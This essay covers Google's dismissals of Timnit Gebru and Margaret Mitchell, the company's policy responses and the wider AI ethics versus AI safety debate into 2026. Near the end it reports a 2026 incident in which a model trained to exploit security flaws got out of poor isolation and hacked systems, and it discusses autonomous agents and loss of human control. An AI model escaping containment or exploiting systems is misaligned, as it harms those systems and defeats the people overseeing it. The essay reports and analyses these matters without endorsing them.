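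Google alleged in January that Mitchell had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts, and in February that she had taken confidential business documents and colleagues' private data. It published no evidence, and it did not list the files, identify the owners of the outside accounts or release the review. These details matter because sending documents to a competitor is far more serious than sending them to one's own personal account or to a lawyer. Notes on how colleagues had treated Gebru would almost inevitably contain private information about those colleagues, so Google's description of the data could fit either a serious leak or evidence gathered for a discrimination complaint.

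Mitchell's account is also incomplete. According to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, she later said that she had been trying to draw attention to racial and sexual inequality and to protest the "problematic firing" of Gebru. That statement and the passage from her lawyers' press release explain her motive, but neither denies that she moved files out of the company. Her account and Google's are compatible, since she may have broken security rules while collecting evidence, and Google may have punished her more harshly because that evidence was against its own managers.

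### New managers and new rules

Google announced most of its response to the Gebru affair in the two days that ended with Mitchell's firing. On Thursday 18 February it put ten teams, including Ethical AI, into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, the vice president who had asked to read "Stochastic Parrots" the previous autumn. Croak, one of Google's few senior Black executives, had done pioneering work on internet voice calls and was then responsible for keeping Google's services running. Axios noted in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) that none of her work had dealt directly with AI ethics. A person familiar with the change told Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Fortune (2021), that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers. The team had asked for this, among other things, in December.

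The team did not see the reorganisation as a victory, and several members learned of it from the press. In a video announcing her appointment, Croak said there was "quite a lot of conflict" in the field over whose definition of fairness to use, and that she wanted people to discuss it more diplomatically. Gebru, who said she had once confided in Croak, told VentureBeat it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done. Croak reported to Dean, so he kept ultimate control of the team.

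On the Friday, hours before Mitchell's announcement, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote. "And for that, I am sorry." He acknowledged that the episode had hurt some Black and female employees, but NDTV pointed out that he did not apologise to Gebru directly. Google did not disclose the inquiry's findings. It told VentureBeat that its legal team had worked with outside lawyers, but gave no details when asked what it had done to meet the employees' demands.

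Google did announce new policies. The performance reviews of executives at vice-president level and above would depend partly on diversity goals, and Axios reported that their pay would too. Google would also double the human-resources staff working on employee retention and involve human resources more closely in "sensitive" departures. Simonite suggests that by changing executives' reviews, Google quietly conceded Gebru's complaint that leaders faced no consequences for failing on diversity. The company later retreated from part of this programme. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had scrapped its diversity hiring goals after reviewing such programmes for a year, and while considering what recent court decisions and executive orders required of it as a federal contractor.

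By the end of February 2021, the demands stood as follows.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take Kacholia out of the team's management | Ethical AI team | Met |
| Explain the paper's rejection to the team | Petition | Unclear; Dean and Kacholia met researchers in December, with Croak as moderator |
| Tell the public what happened | Petition | Not met; Google withheld its findings |
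| Commit publicly to research integrity and academic freedom | Both | Not met; Google promised clearer review rules |
| Offer Gebru a more senior job | Ethical AI team | Not met |
| Have Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru | Ethical AI team | Not met; Dean apologised to staff |
| Train managers in racial literacy | Ethical AI team | Not among the changes Google announced |

Google also promised in 2021 to double the number of people working on AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 walkout, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". A year later, Google would not give Emerging Tech Brew (2022) a timetable or any figures for staff and funding.

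### The review of sensitive papers

Google had already tightened its research review policy before staff demanded academic freedom. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review to its ordinary checks. According to Dave and Dastin, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. Mitchell had warned publicly that the policy could lead to censorship.

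One of the three papers showed how people could extract text that a language model had memorised from its training data, a risk "Stochastic Parrots" also describes. On 8 February one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, the lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also made the authors delete references to Google's technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and a finding that AI had leaked copyrighted material. Carlini wrote that when a lawyer requires researchers to make a worry sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

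Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had edited the paper thoroughly because the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That could account for "breach" and perhaps for the passage on copyright. It doesn't adequately explain why Google's name was removed from the discussion or why "concerns" became "considerations", since neither word is a legal term. The case supports Gebru's claim that the company interfered with research that reflected badly on its products. It also makes Google's treatment of her own paper look stranger, because here the company negotiated the text, though in a heavy-handed way, and let the paper appear.

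Dean told a staff meeting in February that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Ghahramani to clarify the rules. Managers were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and planned to introduce it by the end of June. They said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of research critical of itself. But a Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Clearer rules might have spared Gebru from being ordered to withdraw a paper six weeks after its approval. They would also have given the product leaders who, by her account, objected to the paper an earlier and more formal chance to do so. According to NDTV, Dean did not address whether the ethics team could criticise the technology in Google's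 own products.

### Resignations and outside sanctions

David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, left on 19 January after 16 years. KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit* describes his resignation letter of 5 January, in which he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left in early February. NDTV reported that he blamed Google's mistreatment of both Gebru and April Christina Curley, a Black recruiter who said the company had wrongly fired her in 2020. Curley's account had already led an organisation that connects students at historically Black colleges with employers to cancel its agreement with Google.

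The most senior person to leave was Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell and had spent about 14 years at Google. He resigned on 6 April and later joined Apple. Nobody had consulted him about Gebru's removal in December, and he wrote on Facebook that month that he was stunned by it. In the February reorganisation, Google took the Ethical AI team away from him. Croak told staff that Google wanted managers who could concentrate on the subject, which had been only a small part of Bengio's job. In his farewell email he wrote of "other exciting opportunities" and did not mention the firings, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced his decision. The team kept losing members. Hanna and Dylan Baker left in February 2022 to join the research institute that Gebru had founded. The newsletter of the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, reprinted their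 resignation letters under the title *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022).

Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Mitchell had foreseen something like this and, before the paper's fate was decided, had told executives that publishing it would strengthen the argument that Google could police itself.

FAccT, the conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots", removed Google from its list of sponsors. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who works on AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. When he applied in December 2020, he had considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do. The sums were small for Google, which lost more in standing among the researchers whose approval it had sought by sponsoring their conferences and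 hiring their best-known colleagues. Dean admitted in a May 2021 interview that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Soon afterwards, Simonite notes, the company announced that large language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant.

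## The episode in the argument between AI ethics and AI safety

### What each side holds

People who worry about AI had divided into two camps well before Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs. Researchers in AI ethics study harm that systems do now, such as discrimination, badly paid labour and environmental damage. They argue that particular companies cause this harm and that courts and regulators can hold those companies accountable. Researchers in AI safety study severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Their main argument is that developers train a system to score well on some measure but cannot check what goals it learns. If such a system became more capable than the people in charge of it, they might be unable to correct a mistake, which some safety researchers think could lead to human extinction.

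A person can believe both that AI is causing harm now and that it could cause a catastrophe later. The two groups disagree mostly about evidence, attention and trust. Ethics researchers ask why a speculative disaster should come before harm they can already measure, and they point out how readily the companies building AI talk about the disaster. Safety researchers reply that by the time anyone could measure an extinction, it would be too late to prevent it.

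Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s. Simonite dates the first academic workshop on fairness in machine learning to 2014, when its founders struggled to convince colleagues that there was much to discuss. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on AI. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said that she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. She said he answered that climate change would not kill every human being but AI could.

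Gebru set out her view in a 2016 Facebook post, written after the conference where she had counted six Black people. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote, as quoted in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021). She worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance" among AI researchers, and thought that if the field shut many people out, its technology would benefit a few and harm a great many. The division and her place in it therefore predated the dispute with Google, which gave her a personal example of what can happen when the companies that sell a technology also employ the people who study its harms.

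### An institute outside the companies

Simonite points out that in older industries such as chemicals and mining, independent experts are wary of researchers whom companies pay to study pollution. In AI, company researchers were central to the study of harm, and Gebru's removal made their role look precarious. She concluded that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure.

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million, mostly from charitable foundations. According to Fortune (2022), DAIR approaches AI from the perspective of the people and places it is most likely to harm. Gebru rejects the industry's preference for a single model that does everything. "We have to work context by context, community by community," she said in a talk reported by Stanford's AI institute,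 HAI. In the same talk, she described about 200 people in Nairobi who reviewed violent videos for a Meta subcontractor, some for as little as $1.50 an hour.

One of Gebru's models for the alternative is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving a language and runs them on its own computers. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that she was drawn to computer science by the question of how little memory or time a task needed, whereas the large companies now ask what they could do with unlimited data and chips. She wants research money to come from neither corporations nor the military.

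### The case against the safety movement

From 2022 Gebru applied the same suspicion of funders to AI safety. That November, Wired published her essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, weeks after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum of money. Gebru argued that wealthy people in and around the movement had paid for research on preventing an AI catastrophe while also investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were building ever larger language models. In her view, they had helped start the race they said they feared and had left less money and attention for people AI was already harming.

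Some donors were also investors, which is a good reason to check their judgement about which companies are safe. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A funder's interests can make a study suspect, but someone still has to examine the evidence to find out whether the danger is real.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. The paper's four listed authors, including Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made text and images, but rejected its talk of powerful digital minds. They wanted attention on worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for laws that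 would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do. They disagreed with the letter mainly about why companies should be restrained, and a pause justified by future superintelligence would have left existing systems on sale.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When CNN asked him about Gebru, he said that her concerns were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the former Google organiser, told Fast Company that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. She also rejects the ranking, arguing in remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens the existence of many poor and marginalised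 people. She says that waiting for a danger that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others' lives do not matter until then.

Hinton's comparison is right if it means only that the death of everyone would be worse than any harm Gebru had described. How much effort each problem deserves also depends on how likely it is and what people can do about it, which he didn't address. Whittaker's argument is strong against anyone who proposes to wait, but Hinton hadn't proposed that. Her complaint about his conduct is more convincing. Hinton was Google's most famous AI scientist when it forced out two researchers for what they saw as inconvenient work, and he had a chance to defend the independence he later wanted for himself.

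Gebru made her most ambitious argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper she wrote with Émile Torres. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* describes Torres as a philosopher and historian of human extinction. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements seek to improve or replace the human body with technology, some expect intelligent machines to transform the world, and longtermists give great moral weight to the huge number of people who might live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics through shared members and a shared interest in ranking people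 by intelligence. They say the bundle lets its followers present AGI as the route to utopia, and its failure as the route to extinction, while ignoring the people the work harms.

The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. A bridge or a drug is tested against a stated purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can specify the conditions under which it would be safe. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend narrow systems with defined uses, as Gebru had in her work on datasheets.

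The second argument is better. The historical thesis documents real friendships, donations and borrowed ideas among the founders of AI companies, but where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. The label also covers both some rationalists who have spent years trying to stop the development of AGI and people who want to speed it up. A researcher can also fear losing control of AI without accepting any of the seven doctrines.

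### What Gebru says in 2026

Gebru's memoir and manifesto, *Deep Unlearning*, is not out yet. She sold it in 2024 under the title *The View from Somewhere*, and Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru's AI Clarion Call* (2024) gave its publication date as autumn 2026. Simon & Schuster now lists the American edition for 16 February 2027, and Verso lists the British edition for 2 March.

Gebru says on her Mastodon profile that Google fired her "for writing about the dangers of large language models" and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. This claim is more definite than the public evidence supports. Gebru was also less certain in December 2020, when she said she did not know whether the paper was the real cause.

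Her views on extinction reached a larger audience in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were warning of catastrophe. She told Wired that month that talk of catastrophe was a distraction. On 29 September President Trump and the companies' executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she told Goodman (2026) that the executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and that the result was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

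She explained her reasoning more fully in an interview with The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, republished by Eastmoney (2026). She argued that when a company calls its product dangerously powerful, it is advertising the product. It is also signaling to the government that a rival country must not develop the technology first, which discourages officials from obstructing the company. When something goes wrong, she said, people then discuss a runaway machine instead of a careless company. Her example was an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press had reported the incident as an AI escaping and hacking, but she said OpenAI's researchers had trained a model to exploit security flaws and then tested it without properly isolating it from the internet.

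Poor isolation explains how the model got out, and Gebru is right that the company should be held responsible for it. But safety researchers worry about this combination of human carelessness and a system that can exploit it. Better isolation and legal liability would help on either account.

Her claims about motive are harder to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying their warnings as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using them as an excuse to postpone the sale. If self-interest would explain both holding the sale and delaying it, neither is evidence of self-interest.

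She also doubts the outside evaluators. She told The Paper that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, depends on effective altruist donors such as Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also led an early investment in Anthropic. She says that evaluators and the people whose models they test are friends, housemates and even spouses, and she wants experienced security specialists to inspect the companies instead. Her years at Google make the demand easy to understand. Shared donors are a reason to bring in additional auditors, but they aren't evidence that any particular METR finding is wrong.

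### The replies

Some critics of the industry agree with Gebru on the main point. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that executives who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while they get rich. Others on the left have moved the opposite way. The Nation once ran a podcast with Gebru called *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, but in September 2026 it published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Futrelle's conclusion complicates the theory of regulatory capture, because it shows that fear of catastrophe can lead people to demand binding rules as easily as voluntary ones.

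Gebru dismisses warnings from people who have worked at the leading companies, and says they should publish papers with data and code for others to check. She had in mind Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who said on television that humanity might not survive five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects that forecast, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he distinguishes it from Coxon's account of what colleagues at the two companies believe, which Coxon was in a position to know. Marcus's standard is fairer, because much of what the public knows about Google's objections to "Stochastic Parrots" comes from Gebru's own memory and notes and would not have come out through peer review.

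Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a present danger, although he ranks the risk of extinction higher. His case is a counterexample to the idea that fear of the future makes people indifferent to what their employer is doing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) gives broader evidence, from three survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were already more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading headlines about catastrophic risk made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments measured opinions shortly after reading, so Gebru could still be right that the subject takes up lawmakers' time and donors' money, but showing this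 would require evidence about budgets and legislation.

### Mitchell's own position

Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face after leaving Google. She signed the 2023 reply to the pause letter, but her later work does not simply follow Gebru's. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which she wrote with three colleagues at Hugging Face, concerns programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The paper sorts them into five levels, from a model whose output does not affect what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code without human limits. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people rise as people give these programs more control. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles, and people averted disaster by checking other sources. They want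 developers to stop short of the highest level and build agents that a person can still overrule.

A safety researcher could accept nearly all of Mitchell's argument. It doesn't depend on predicting a superintelligence, since a mediocre program with too much authority could also have started a nuclear war. But Mitchell treats loss of human control as a danger in its own right, while Gebru, in her 2026 interviews, mostly treats it as a story that companies tell.

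Mitchell is closer to Gebru on AGI. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers do not agree on what AGI means, and that such a vague goal encourages bad science, hides political choices about which abilities matter and excludes people who might have chosen other goals. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and involving a wider group of people in choosing them. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, and they don't use the TESCREAL thesis.

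### Parrots and proofs

In October 2026 Gebru told The Paper that language models were still stochastic parrots, and that the features companies have added since GPT-3 do not change the underlying mechanism. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

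Claude cannot have repeated a proof that nobody had written, so "parrot" in its ordinary sense is now wrong. The result also weakens the argument in "Stochastic Parrots" that larger models were drawing researchers away from real progress, at least in mathematics.

Bender and Koller's narrower claim, that text alone cannot teach meaning, may still be true. Mathematics is a poor test of it, because a computer can check a proof by its form alone. Today's models are also an imperfect test, since developers now reward them for correct answers as well as training them to predict text. So someone can still deny that Claude understands what a prime number is, but that denial is no longer much use for predicting what Claude can do. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding, its lack of understanding puts no obvious limit on what else it can do, and the argument for AI safety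 depends on what systems can do.

Gebru cited a military error as evidence that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce text without understanding it. According to The Paper, an American AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and officers were preparing to board it when one of them discovered that the report was AI-generated and false. The incident is a good example of a different claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", that fluent text hides mistakes and people trust it too much. But it is weak evidence that the models lack understanding, because people who understand a subject also make errors.

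Most of the paper's warnings about harm don't depend on whether a model understands language. A model that understood every word could still absorb prejudice from its training text, reveal private details and use a great deal of electricity. Gebru was still making the point about prejudice in August 2026, when she told Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views". But the title of a forum post by thdr, *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, overstates the case. The first warning on the list discussed there, that large models would have no actual understanding of language, has proved the least accurate.

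### Whether the two fields are really separate

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the division in *Mind the Gap!* (2025). They examined 6,442 papers from twelve leading conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. More than 80% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields, so the connection depends on a small number of people.

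The split in authorship is therefore real, but it may exaggerate the difference in subject matter. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much safety research deals with practical faults in current systems, such as errors caused by small changes to the input. A researcher who studies these faults may have more in common with Mitchell than with someone who theorizes about human extinction, even if they have never written a paper with either.

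Neither study connects the division to Google. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, the year Gebru left, so they cover almost no earlier period for comparison. The two fields already had different conferences, donors and academic backgrounds, and after 2022 the success of ChatGPT brought new people and money into both. Finding an effect of the departures would require comparing how often ethics and safety researchers collaborated or cited one another before and after December 2020, and checking whether the change was greatest among those close to Google's team.
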